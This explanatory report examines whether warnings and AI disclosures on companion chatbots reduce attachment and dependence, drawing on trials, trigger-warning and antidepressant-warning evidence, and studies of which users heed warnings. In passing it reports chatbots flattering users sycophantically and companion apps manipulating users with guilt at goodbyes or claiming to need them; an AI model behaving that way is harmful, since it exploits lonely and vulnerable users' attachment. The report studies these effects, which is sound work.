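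Companies may be reluctant to remove the flattery, because participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies as better and were 13% more inclined to return. Sycophancy also doesn't always make a chatbot harmful in every respect. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that conversations with a ChatGPT-like model made people's choices less polarised, even though the model was sycophantic on average.

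*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to companion use. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. At the higher settings it joked, expressed feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while at the lower settings it was formal and distant.

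People who used relationship-seeking versions became more attached than people who used relationship-avoiding ones. Their sadness when conversations ended and their desire for future AI companionship were each about 6 points higher on 100-point scales. But the two groups had no discernible difference in emotional or social health. The relationship-seeking versions were also 11 points more engaging at first, but this advantage shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session.

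Some participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that researchers associate with dependence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also about emotional and personal matters, the increase was one in every 11. The pattern is an early sign, not a diagnosis, and the comparison is with a deliberately cold chatbot, which few companies would sell as a companion.

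The trial suggests that a company might reduce attachment by making its chatbot slightly less relationship-seeking, without removing all warmth. Attachment was highest with moderately relationship-seeking versions and lower at both extremes. The typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from the unadjusted Llama model to the setting with the highest attachment. The researchers didn't test a small reduction in a commercial product. They also didn't include a warning, so the trial can't show whether users who knew about these effects would have become less attached.

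### What nobody has measured

The best evidence from actual companion users is not experimental. Namvarpour and Chang (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied how teenagers come to rely on companion chatbots. Users described comfort and recognition, but also emotional dependence and disruption to school and social life. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards it. That is one more reason to expect little from telling users they are talking to an AI. Some researchers argue that repeated reminders could also cause distress, according to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. But this evidence does not show how users would respond to a warning about dependence itself.

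An eight-turn conversation is too short to show whether a warning prevents attachment, because people develop almost no dependence in one sitting. Guingrich and Graziano cite research suggesting that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use to form. In a separate experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people had only one conversation. A month later, those who had talked to a relationship-seeking version showed no clear increase in their desire for AI companionship.

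Longer trials have tested things other than warnings. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The trial varied whether people used text or voice and what they talked about, but not whether they saw a warning. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described another four-week experiment, with more than 12,000 French adults, in which chatbot conversations left people lonelier. Even a month is short compared with a relationship with a chatbot that may last for years.

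University researchers could test warnings on companion chatbots by randomly assigning new users to no notice, an AI disclosure, a warning about dependence or a less relationship-seeking companion, and following them for six months. About 700 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.15 on a questionnaire about dependence, though the researchers would have to recruit more to allow for dropouts. Records of how long people chatted and how often they saw friends would be better evidence than their opinions of the companion.

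Detecting an effect on serious clinical harm would require a far larger trial. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If a warning reduced that share to 0.12%, a trial would need roughly 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only a company with a very large number of users could easily run such a trial. Even then, it would be counting messages that its software had flagged, and a user who stopped mentioning suicide to the chatbot might be no safer.

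## Can a warning leave users worse off?

Nobody seems to have tested whether a notice on an AI companion makes its users lonelier or more distressed. Two researchers argue that it could, especially for people who have nobody else to talk to. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Trigger warnings reliably make people anxious before they see the material. Some researchers blame a US warning on antidepressants for thousands of suicides, but the evidence for that is weak.

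### The case against repeating that a companion is an AI

In *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University objected to laws that make companies repeat an AI disclosure during a conversation. New York also requires the disclosure to remind users that the AI companion "is unable to feel human emotion", according to *Ask the expert*, an interview with Campos-Castillo (Higley, 2026).

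Laestadius and colleagues start from the premise that people who grow attached to a companion chatbot usually know it is an AI. Their earlier study of Replika found users forming long friendships and romances with a chatbot they knew was artificial, Laestadius told Kokal (2026) in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, found that 32% of discussions were about real feelings for partners that users understood to be artificial.

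People may confide in a chatbot "precisely because they know it isn't human", as Campos-Castillo told the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. A chatbot won't tease them or turn their school against them. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so telling users that a chatbot isn't human could strengthen the bond that lawmakers want to weaken.

Reminding users that a companion chatbot isn't human could also hurt them. Some users take comfort from a companion but are sad that it isn't human, which researchers call a "bittersweet paradox". Campos-Castillo fears that, in the most extreme case, a user who hears that the companion can't be reached in this reality might attempt suicide to join it.

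These steps have very different amounts of support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Attached users know the companion is an AI | Strong: interviews, users' posts, and an experiment in which 98% of people knew without a notice |
| Knowing this makes people confide more | Moderate: mostly users' own explanations |
| Confiding deepens attachment | Good: decades of research on human relationships, and studies that followed chatbot users over time |
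| An AI disclosure makes people confide more | Conjecture |
| An AI disclosure makes lonely users sadder | Inference from interviews, with no direct test |
| An AI disclosure can lead to suicidal thoughts | Conjecture based on a few deaths |

The fourth step fits badly with the first. If users already confide in the companion because they know it is an AI, the notice gives them no new reason to confide. The fifth step doesn't have this problem, because a reminder can hurt people even when it tells them nothing new, as when someone mentions a widower's dead wife to him.

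Laestadius also told Kokal that Replika users were most distressed when the chatbot behaved erratically and broke the illusion, and that some described feeling suicidal. Losing a companion can be worse. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes a study of the companion app Soulmate, in which most users regarded its shutdown as a death. But a notice leaves the companion's personality and memory intact, so it would probably cause less distress than these events did. These cases do suggest that the notice should come from the app rather than the companion, because a companion that suddenly says it feels nothing might seem to have changed.

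There is less evidence on suicide. Campos-Castillo cites a young person whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot. She also cites two teenagers who died after regularly talking with chatbots. They had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. She says it is unclear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or whether both came from other troubles. Nobody has compared users who saw AI disclosures with similar users who didn't.

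### The opposite advice

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) tells developers to "clearly and persistently disclose" that the user is talking to an AI. It argues that users often misunderstand the relationship and that the illusion of human connection makes them more likely to reveal sensitive information.

The two sides therefore disagree about why people confide in chatbots. A disclosure should reduce confiding if the illusion of a human listener encourages it, but could do nothing or even increase it if people open up because the listener isn't human. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review, found that human-like features sometimes reduce how much people tell counselling chatbots, which slightly favours Laestadius and Campos-Castillo. Both explanations could be right about different users.

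They disagree less about what users understand. Laestadius accepts that people can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is a bit sentient. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* describes a similar idea that relationship researchers call "dual consciousness", in which a person knows that the chatbot cannot truly care but feels connected anyway. The psychologists worry most about young people. *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (Gallagher, 2025) reports that an earlier advisory from the association warned that adolescents may struggle to tell simulated empathy from human understanding.

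The two halves of New York's notice could therefore have different effects. Most users already know that a chatbot is "not a human". But some half believe that it has feelings, so reading that it is "unable to feel human emotion" is more likely to change how they see the companion, and also more likely to hurt them. Zhang and colleagues want companies to state explicitly that a chatbot has no feelings and cannot replace human care. Researchers could test each half of the notice separately.

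Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want users to know that they are talking to a chatbot. Laestadius would prohibit chatbots from lying about what they are, and companies from marketing them ambiguously. For disclosures during a conversation, both researchers want studies of the best wording and of when to send or withhold a notice. They expect notices to do less harm in less emotional conversations than when someone has come to the chatbot because they are lonely.

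A three-hour timer goes off regardless of what the user is discussing, so it can interrupt someone describing a parent's death as easily as someone asking about a recipe. Oduro's proposed warnings would appear at the emotional moments when Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think an AI disclosure is riskiest, although a warning about dependence may affect people differently from a reminder that the chatbot is an AI. A sensible compromise would be to postpone the AI disclosure when a user is in distress and offer a way to reach a human instead.

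### Trigger warnings

Trigger warnings tell people that a text, image or film may bring back painful memories or emotions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the results of studies on the effects of these warnings. The researchers started with 407 articles and excluded general notices such as film age ratings, according to The Mental Elf, a website about mental-health research. Twelve reports met their criteria.

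| Outcome | When or how researchers measured it | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory anxiety | After the warning, before the material | Increased |
| Distress | After the material | None |
| Avoidance | Whether people skipped the material | None, or less avoidance in some circumstances |
| Learning | Understanding of the material | None |

Trigger warnings made people more apprehensive but did not make the material easier to bear. The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* reports that the apprehension was also detectable in people's heart rates. In one study, people choosing between articles were more likely to pick those with warnings. The researchers suggest a "forbidden fruit" effect (Medical Xpress, 2023) and note that trigger warnings typically describe a distressing reaction without explaining how to reduce it.

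New York's proposed banner about dependency has the same omission, so it might only make users uneasy. It could even attract some teenagers by implying that companions are powerful enough to be dangerous, though a single study of article choices is weak evidence for this.

A banner on a companion chatbot would probably cause milder anxiety than a trigger warning, because it comes before a conversation users expect to enjoy rather than something unpleasant. The anxiety should also fade as users stop noticing the banner. But a companion company would need to worry most about trauma survivors and people with depression. Some of the trigger-warning samples included few trauma survivors, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* describes how people with depression respond as a question for future research.

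### The warning on antidepressants

A warning could do much more serious harm by frightening people away from something that helps them, as may have happened with antidepressants. In October 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people under 18. In 2004 it ordered a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a drug label, which took effect in January 2005. In 2007 it extended the warning to young adults up to 24.

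The danger had good experimental support. According to Psychiatric News' *Text of Black-Box Warning*, the FDA pooled 24 short trials of more than 4,400 young patients. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in 4% of those taking an antidepressant and 2% of those taking a placebo. No patients died by suicide. The agency wanted doctors and families to watch young patients closely, especially early in treatment.

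In *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) reviewed 34 studies of what happened after the warnings and relied on the 11 that met their standards for limiting bias. Only one measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, and it found no evidence that they did. Several found large falls in care, which The Hospitalist, a medical news site, put at 20% to 40% for doctor visits about depression and 20% to 50% for antidepressant use. Suicide deaths then rose, as did poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the reviewers used as a proxy for suicide attempts.

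Psychiatric News' *Youth Suicides Increased After FDA Required Antidepressant Warnings* describes a study that compared deaths among people aged 10 to 24 from 1990 to 2002 with those from 2005 to 2017, treating the two years in between as a transition. Khan, Arora and Prasad (2026) went further in *A Tragic Unintended Consequence*, an article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*. They attributed the deaths of 2,365 children and 3,593 young adults to the FDA warning, arguing that doctors avoided diagnosing depression because they feared being sued if a patient on antidepressants died.

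Three former FDA scientists disagree. Stone, Mosholder and Hammad (2026), in *In Defense of the Boxed Warning*, point out that youth suicides fell between 2004 and 2007, while prescribing to young people was falling. Prescribing had recovered by about 2011, but suicide among girls rose steeply only after that. They also argue that news coverage, lawsuits and a roughly 35% cut in drug companies' promotional spending could explain much of the fall in prescribing, which occurred in every age group up to 54.

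Their figures for the early decline in suicides depend heavily on the starting year, because the rate among girls was unusually high in 2004. The last column below starts the comparison a year earlier, using their own table of national rates.

| Group | Change in suicide rate, 2004–2007 | Change, 2003–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Girls 10–14 | −46% | −5% |
| Girls 15–19 | −30% | −8% |
| Boys 10–14 | −29% | −30% |
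| Boys 15–19 | −13% | −5% |

Three of the four declines shrink a lot, but none becomes an increase. If less treatment quickly caused more suicides, at least some of these rates should have gone up.

The critics also object to how researchers measured harm. Stone and colleagues describe some of the outcomes as unvalidated proxies. A drug poisoning can be an accident, and counting poisonings misses suicide attempts by other methods. An influential 2007 study linked a 22% drop in prescriptions to more youth suicides, but Stone and colleagues note that the suicides rose in 2004, before the prescriptions fell in 2005. In *Duty to Warn*, Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) also argue that a study which found no increased risk from fluoxetine (Prozac) in young people probably used an invalid measure of suicidality.

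In a reply published by the Cato Institute, Khan's side acknowledged that a direct causal link is "methodologically difficult" to establish. They still want the FDA to move the information from the box to the ordinary warnings section and then check whether outcomes improve. That would be another before-and-after comparison, with the same weakness as the earlier ones.

The fall in treatment is well documented, and the warning and its publicity probably contributed to it, but the evidence that this caused thousands of deaths is much weaker. The boxed warning was still in force in July 2026, according to Kaiser Permanente's *FDA Advisories for Antidepressants*. The FDA does withdraw suicide warnings when it has enough evidence. In January 2026 it asked the makers of three weight-loss drugs to remove theirs, after a review of 91 placebo-controlled trials and a large study of insurance claims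 (epocrates, *FDA requests removal of suicide warning from GLP-1 drug labels*, 2026). Britain has moved towards stronger antidepressant warnings. Its medicines regulator, the MHRA, announced in October that it was improving how patients of all ages learn about suicidal thoughts (*Antidepressants*, 2026).

A warning on companion chatbots could do similar damage if it led someone to give up a chatbot that was helping them and they found no replacement. The loss might be small, since the evidence that companions help is mixed. The boxed warning also differed in that it mainly addressed doctors, who had their own legal reasons to be cautious, whereas a companion user decides alone. Still, the case shows that a warning meant to make people careful may make them stay away instead. A companion warning could put off casual users who benefit while the most attached users carry on.

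### False reassurance

A warning could also make a product seem safer than it is. Minnesota's social media label begins by naming the state as its source, and some readers might infer that officials have examined the platform. Users might also trust a company more because it was frank about one danger.

Nobody appears to have tested either idea on companion users. The closest evidence concerns what researchers call therapeutic misconception. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found two articles suggesting that simulated empathy, or words such as "compassionate" in a product's description, can lead people to overestimate the support a chatbot can provide. The American Psychological Association warns that some products gain false credibility by claiming to offer therapy. In both cases the false impression comes from the chatbot or its marketing, and a warning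 might correct it.

The experiments in the previous section provide some evidence that warnings don't falsely reassure users, since neither the flattery banners Ibrahim and colleagues tested nor the warning about persuasion raised trust. But the experiments don't show whether people thought anyone had checked the product.

The worry that a warning could leave users worse off is more plausible when the warning is accurate about one thing and the product misleads users about another. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation, including appeals to guilt, when users said goodbye. An app could accurately disclose that it is an AI every three hours and still manipulate users in this way.

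If notices appear only when software detects trouble, users may take the absence of one as a sign that all is well. Platformer estimates that 1.2 million ChatGPT users show heightened emotional attachment in a given week. If the software missed 10% of them, about 120,000 people would get no notice, and those who knew about the system might conclude that they were fine. Companies could reduce this risk by telling users that the software misses cases.

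### What a trial would have to measure

The experiments in the previous section mostly measured trust, opinions and intentions, so they can't rule out the harms that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe. The flattery banners didn't clearly change how cared for people felt, which is mildly reassuring, but those people had no existing relationship with the research chatbot to lose.

A trial designed to find harm would recruit existing users of companion chatbots, including isolated ones, and randomly assign them to different notices or none. Researchers would measure distress and loneliness shortly after a notice appeared and again over the following weeks. They would also need to measure how much people confided, how attached they became, and whether they believed a regulator had approved the product. They should compare people by the notice they were assigned, not the one they remember,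 because many people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment recalled a notice they had never seen.

Studies of warnings would also have to follow people who stop using the chatbot. If a warning persuades someone to delete the app and they then become more isolated, the company can tell from its records only that they stopped using it. A company that studied only its remaining users could count that person as a success.

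For common harms such as loneliness, researchers would need to decide in advance how large an increase the trial should rule out. To rule out an increase of *d* = 0.1, they would need about 1,600 people per group for an 80% chance of success if the notice had no effect. Trials of rare harms would need far more people, and the table shows the numbers required for an 80% chance of detecting an increase. The first two rows use rates close to those in the antidepressant trials for under-18s and for adults aged 18 to 24. The other rows start from OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week.

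| Rate without the notice | Rate with the notice | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 4,700 |
| 0.15% | 0.30% | 15,700 |
| 0.15% | 0.18% | 287,000 |

A trial with no suicide attempts can still miss a serious risk. If none occur among *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a trial of 1,000 people, that is 3 in 1,000, which would mean thousands of attempts in a product with millions of users.

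Pooling results is one solution. The antidepressant trials averaged only about 180 young patients each, too few for any one trial to reveal a doubling from 2% to 4%, but the pooled results did. Researchers who study companion notices could make pooling possible by agreeing now on how to define and record self-harm.

Ethical safeguards in trials make any harm from a warning harder to detect. Hughes and Wilkinson (2026), in *Rapid Antidepressants and Suicide Risk*, explain that trials with suicidal patients provide close monitoring and emergency care, which makes it harder to see what the treatment itself adds. A trial of chatbot warnings would have to provide similar help, so a warning that looked harmless in the trial might be more dangerous to someone alone at home.

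Laestadius told Kokal that it is hard to reproduce an emotional crisis in a laboratory or to get ethical approval to study people who are in crisis. She said chatbot companies hold the data researchers need, and she wants them to share the data and commit to publishing the findings, whatever they are. Comparing users before and after the next state laws take effect in 2027 would invite the same dispute as the antidepressant warning. Where the law leaves companies a choice, they could randomly vary the timing and wording of their notices, and end the test early if one version appeared to be hurting people.

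## Which users heed warnings, and are they the ones at risk?

The people who most need a warning are often the least likely to change because of it. After the United States put warning labels on alcohol in 1989, light drinkers among pregnant women in Detroit cut back slightly, but heavier drinkers did not. In an experiment with young Americans, picture warnings on cigarettes changed the plans of occasional smokers but not of daily ones. If warnings on companion chatbots work the same way, they will mostly affect people who are already fairly safe.

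### Cost, familiarity and education

People comply with a warning more readily when complying is easy. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) combined 243 results from 66 articles. Labels about using a product safely had a correlation of 0.39 with behaviour (*d* ≈ 0.85), compared with 0.18 (*d* ≈ 0.37) for labels meant to make people cut down or stop. The difference in effort probably explains much of the gap, since putting on gloves takes a few seconds but giving up a habit can take months.

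Occupational Health & Safety's *Why Warnings Fail* (2004) gives the example of a library that bans mobile phones but sets aside a small room on each floor for calls. Most people will walk to the room, because they can still make their call. Fewer would comply if they had to leave the building.

People who follow advice to spend less time with a companion chatbot give up some of what they came for. More people might follow advice to check with a friend before acting on what the chatbot says about a relationship, because they could keep talking to it. But that advice would do little for someone who can't stop using the chatbot.

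Some companion chatbots also make leaving harder. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that claimed to need them or told them that family and friends wouldn't understand. One companion constantly asked its user for reassurance that she loved it. This user would have to abandon something that seems to depend on her in order to heed a warning.

Regular users of a product are more likely to see its warnings but may be harder to convince. *Warning about drinking during pregnancy*, a French study, found that 77.3% of drinkers had noticed the pregnancy warning on alcohol containers, compared with 54.3% of non-drinkers. But frequent drinkers tend to find alcohol warnings less believable than occasional drinkers do.

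Education made a smaller difference in the French study, where 59.7% of less educated women and 68.6% of more educated women had noticed the warning. Of those who had noticed it, 98.6% understood it as advice not to drink at all. The wording of New York's proposed banner is much harder to turn into advice, so education and reading ability could matter more there.

### Light and heavy users of alcohol and cigarettes

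The Detroit study is the clearest real-world example of a warning that reached the wrong people. *FAS Prevention Strategies* (Hankin, 1994), a review of efforts to prevent fetal alcohol syndrome, describes interviews with 3,572 mostly poor women at their first visit to a prenatal clinic. The interviews began five months before the warning label became law. The researchers estimated how much each woman would normally have cut down on drinking during pregnancy, then checked whether women cut down more than that once the label appeared.

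Women who drank less than half an ounce of pure alcohol a day cut back, starting about eight months after the law took effect. The delay makes sense because shops were still selling old stock. But these women cut back by only about one ounce of beer a week. Women who drank more than half an ounce of alcohol a day showed no significant change.

Hankin suggests that experience had reassured the heavier drinkers. 71% of them had been pregnant before, and women who had already given birth were more likely to think that a baby would be healthy even if they drank heavily. Someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year without obvious harm may reason the same way.

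The study wasn't randomised, so something other than the label could have affected the lighter drinkers. More than twenty years later, CanFASD (2016), a Canadian research network on fetal alcohol disorders, wrote in a policy brief that research had still not documented a change in behaviour among high-risk drinkers.

Heavier drinkers can change with more help. Hankin describes a Boston programme that offered counselling at routine prenatal visits. Of 49 heavier drinkers who took part, 33 stopped or cut down significantly by the last three months of pregnancy. The women had chosen to take part and there was no comparison group, so some might have cut down anyway, but two-thirds is still much better than no detectable change.

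Blanton, Snyder and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on cigarette warnings with 1,169 people aged 18 to 24 (*Effect of Graphic Cigarette Warnings on Smoking Intentions in Young Adults*, 2014). They showed some participants the nine picture warnings that a federal appeals court had rejected in 2012, while the rest only read about the plan to introduce them.

| Smoking in the past 30 days | Cigarettes smoked in lifetime | People | Effect of the pictures |
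|---|---|---|---|
| Some days | Fewer than 100 | 75 | Less intention to smoke |
| Some days | 100 or more | 135 | More intention to quit |
| Every day | 100 or more | 125 | No clear effect |

These groups were small, and the experiment measured only intentions, minutes after people saw the pictures, so it could have missed a modest effect on daily smokers. The warnings didn't backfire in any group, even among people who generally resist being told what to do, which somewhat eases the fear that young people will use a product more in defiance of a warning label.

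### Why people at risk find fault with warnings

Heavy users may resist a warning because accepting it would mean admitting they have been harming themselves. Psychologists call this defensive processing. In *Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self?*, Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000) asked 60 female students to read an article linking caffeine to breast cancer. Coffee drinkers' acceptance of its conclusions averaged 4.15 out of 9, compared with 6.22 for women who didn't drink coffee.

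Coffee drinkers might have known more about coffee. An earlier experiment that Sherman and colleagues describe avoids this problem. Researchers invented an enzyme deficiency and led some participants to believe they had it. Those participants rated the condition as less serious than the others did, although nobody could have known about it beforehand.

In another study they describe, students watched a video of young people living with AIDS. Afterwards, students who had never had sex thought they were at greater risk of HIV, but those who had had sex thought they were at less risk than similar students who hadn't seen the video.

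People at risk may also look away from the threatening part of a message. *Eye movement responses to health messages on cigarette packages* found that smokers looked longer at advice on what to do than at information about the danger. Non-smokers looked longer at the danger, but only when it came with a frightening photograph. A warning for heavy users of companion chatbots should probably begin with practical advice.

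Thinking about their values first can make people less defensive. Before giving their opinions of the caffeine article, half of the students in the coffee experiment filled in a questionnaire about their most important value. The coffee drinkers among them had an average acceptance of 7.23 and planned to cut down much more than the other coffee drinkers did. In a second experiment, students who wrote about an important value before watching an AIDS video were more likely to buy condoms afterwards. The idea is that people can accept bad news more easily just after being reminded of something good about themselves. These were small experiments at one university, but a chatbot company could cheaply test the method by asking users about a person or activity they care about before showing the warning.

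Doubt is sometimes justified rather than defensive. The caffeine article was partly false, as the researchers told the students afterwards, so the coffee drinkers' scepticism was partly correct. The evidence that companion chatbots cause psychological harm is mixed, and a heavy user who says so may be reading it correctly.

People can also believe a warning and still think it applies only to others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this "third-person effect" may help explain why their flattery banners had so little influence. Users may have accepted that a chatbot can mislead people by agreeing with them but doubted that it was misleading *them*. The researchers didn't test this explanation or report separate results for different kinds of user.

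This makes it hard to judge a warning's effect by reading it. In *Reactions to threatening health messages* (2012), ten Hoor, Peters and colleagues proposed that frightening messages remain popular partly because people can't easily predict defensive reactions to them. A legislator who has never used a companion chatbot may find a banner about dependency convincing for the same reason the non-drinkers accepted the caffeine article.

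### Which chatbot users are at risk?

Users at risk are hard to identify from their personal characteristics. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) followed up 114 adults a year after an earlier experiment. They defined problematic use as use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. Of nine characteristics, only age reliably predicted it. Loneliness, mental-health status, impulsivity and earlier AI use did not. A study this small would often miss a correlation below about 0.26, so the other characteristics could still matter somewhat.

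People's reasons for using AI were better predictors. Those with stronger motives of any kind, including practical ones, reported more problematic use a year later. This link was explained mainly by their use of AI to manage feelings and work through difficulties, and much less by how often they used it. Part of the link comes from the questionnaire used to measure problematic use, which counts turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a sign of a problem.

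**Lonely or depressed users.** Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose, and confided more in the chatbot. But social network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in whether users named companionship. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) found only a weak link between loneliness and the depth of users' bonds with AI among 467 people who used it socially. So a warning addressed to lonely people would miss many attached users.

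Distressed users may also have trouble connecting the harm to the chatbot. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, found that nearly 44% of vulnerable users had lower and less stable emotional states during and after use. People with mild distress tended to feel better on the day they used the companion and worse afterwards. These users could reasonably conclude that the companion was the only thing helping.

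Isolated people may also benefit less from a warning. The 2017 meta-analysis found that social influence affects how well labels work, and someone with few friends has fewer people to notice the problem or encourage them to act on the warning.

**People prone to psychosis or mania.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that general-purpose chatbots might amplify delusional thinking in people who are already vulnerable. To heed a warning, users must question their own judgement, which is very difficult during a psychotic or manic episode. They might even work the warning into the delusion. A warning would be more useful between episodes, when people who know their history could ask a relative to watch for particular signs. This reasoning is based on the nature of the illness, and these users could respond differently to an actual warning.

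In a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used a chatbot for longer were lonelier and more emotionally dependent by the end (cited in Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026, *Always Want to Use it for Everything*). The trial didn't assign people to different amounts of use, so people who were already lonelier may have chatted more.

Some heavy users already know they have a problem. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed posts from two Reddit communities, including one about chatbot addiction. They classified 153 posts as mainly about relapse, recovery and support. One user had been dependent for about a year when a disgusting reply from the bot made them feel guilty and want to stop. These people need help stopping more than information about the danger.

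*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research on companion users that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but had more signs of problematic use. The same research, as Sahandi and Banks summarise it, labelled another group "AI-Wary Light". The label suggests that people who were wary of AI already used it lightly, a pattern that would make a warning least useful.

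**Young people.** The teenagers in Namvarpour and Chang's study described emotional dependence, but young adults often use the word differently. Milton and colleagues surveyed 290 chatbot users aged 18 to 25. Of these, 74 considered themselves dependent, but their scores on existing questionnaires did not indicate dependence. Participants mostly described dependence as constant use, efficiency and handing over tasks, and they worried about losing abilities. A student who reads that a companion "can foster dependency" might therefore think of relying on it to write essays and miss the warning about emotional dependence.

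### Parents

Parents are a different audience because they have no attachment to the companion. They can read a warning without defending a habit of their own, and can act on it by refusing permission, setting a time limit or talking to the child. They may still believe that only other people's children are at risk.

A parent also has to know what the child is using. Parents have no reason to visit the website with the New York banner unless they already know about the companion. Even parents who ban companion apps may allow a general chatbot for homework. About three-quarters of the adults in Sahandi and Banks's study named a general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, as their AI companion. If teenagers are similar, a parent who checks a phone for companion apps would miss most of these relationships.

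Asking the child may not settle it either, because a 14-year-old could honestly say the app is just for fun while thinking of the chatbot as a friend. Among adult Character.AI users who did not give companionship as their main purpose, 46.8% still described the relationship in terms such as "friend" or "partner".

A warning would be most likely to change what parents allow if they saw it while making a decision. The parent-controlled time limits in the April version of California's SB 1119 would have given them one to make. When a child asked for more time, the app could show the parent how long the child had been chatting, a short description of what the companion does, and the choice to keep or raise the limit. The parent could keep the limit by doing nothing, though the child might argue. A company could test this by showing the information to a random half of parents and comparing how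 many in each group raised the limit.

### How use can fall while harm barely changes

Suppose a companion chatbot has 10,000 light users, who chat for 4 hours a week, and 1,000 heavy users, who chat for 20. Without a warning, 1 in 500 light users and 1 in 5 heavy users are harmed. Anyone who heeds the warning halves both their use and their risk. If 40% of light users and 2% of heavy users heed it, these invented numbers give the following result.

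| | Light users | Heavy users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours without the warning | 40,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Weekly hours with the warning | 32,000 | 19,800 | 51,800 |
| People harmed without the warning | 20 | 200 | 220 |
| People harmed with the warning | 16 | 198 | 214 |

Total use falls by 14%, but harm falls by less than 3%. If each group heeded warnings at the other's rate, use would fall by only 7%, but harm would fall by 18%. A company that published only the fall in use would make the first result look better, even though it prevents less harm.

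Actual use is probably at least as uneven as in the example. Participants in Sahandi and Banks's study spent an average of 5.5 hours a week with their AI companions, and the standard deviation was 7.5 hours. Because nobody can chat for less than zero hours, a standard deviation larger than the average means that a minority must be chatting for far longer than the rest.

A trial of warnings therefore needs enough heavy users to analyse separately. The group size suggested earlier for a six-month trial was 700. If 1 in 11 users is heavy, as in the example, a trial that recruited at random would need more than 15,000 people to include two groups of 700 heavy users. Recruiting heavy users directly would be much cheaper.

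### Could a warning stop light users from becoming heavy ones?

The example leaves out that heavy users were once new users. A warning that seems wasted on a cautious beginner may prevent a problem a year later. Zhang and colleagues found that people who had used Character.AI for longer also used it more intensively. This is consistent with people using it more intensively over time, but it could also mean that less interested users had left.

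Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 light users would later become heavy users, and that 100 of those would come to harm. If 40% of the 500 heed the warning, and half of those who heed it don't become heavy users as a result, there will be 100 fewer heavy users and 20 fewer people harmed. The warning would then protect 26 people in total, up from 6.

But future heavy users may be less receptive from the start. Someone who downloads a companion to escape their problems has more reason to ignore a warning than someone curious about the technology. If only 10% of the 500 heed it, the warning protects 5 of them, for a total of 11.

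The smoking experiment gives some support to the more hopeful version. The pictures reduced the intention to smoke among occasional smokers who had smoked fewer than 100 cigarettes in their lives, some of whom were probably on the way to a daily habit. But most people who try an AI companion may never be in much danger. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that in the 21-day trial comparing Replika with word games, the games were more habit-forming four weeks after the study ended.

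The best time for an early warning may be some weeks after sign-up. Suh and colleagues found that even people with practical motives tended to report more problems if they used AI for emotional purposes. Someone who signs up for help with spreadsheets has no reason to think a warning about emotional dependence applies to them, but they might take it seriously the first time they ask the chatbot about a divorce. A company could show the warning once, at that point, before the user has much to give up.

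Researchers could test this by asking new users why they signed up, randomly assigning them to get a warning at sign-up, a warning at their first emotional conversation or no warning, and following them for a year. The most important comparison would be among people who signed up to escape their problems or relieve loneliness.

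## When is a chatbot company liable for failing to warn?

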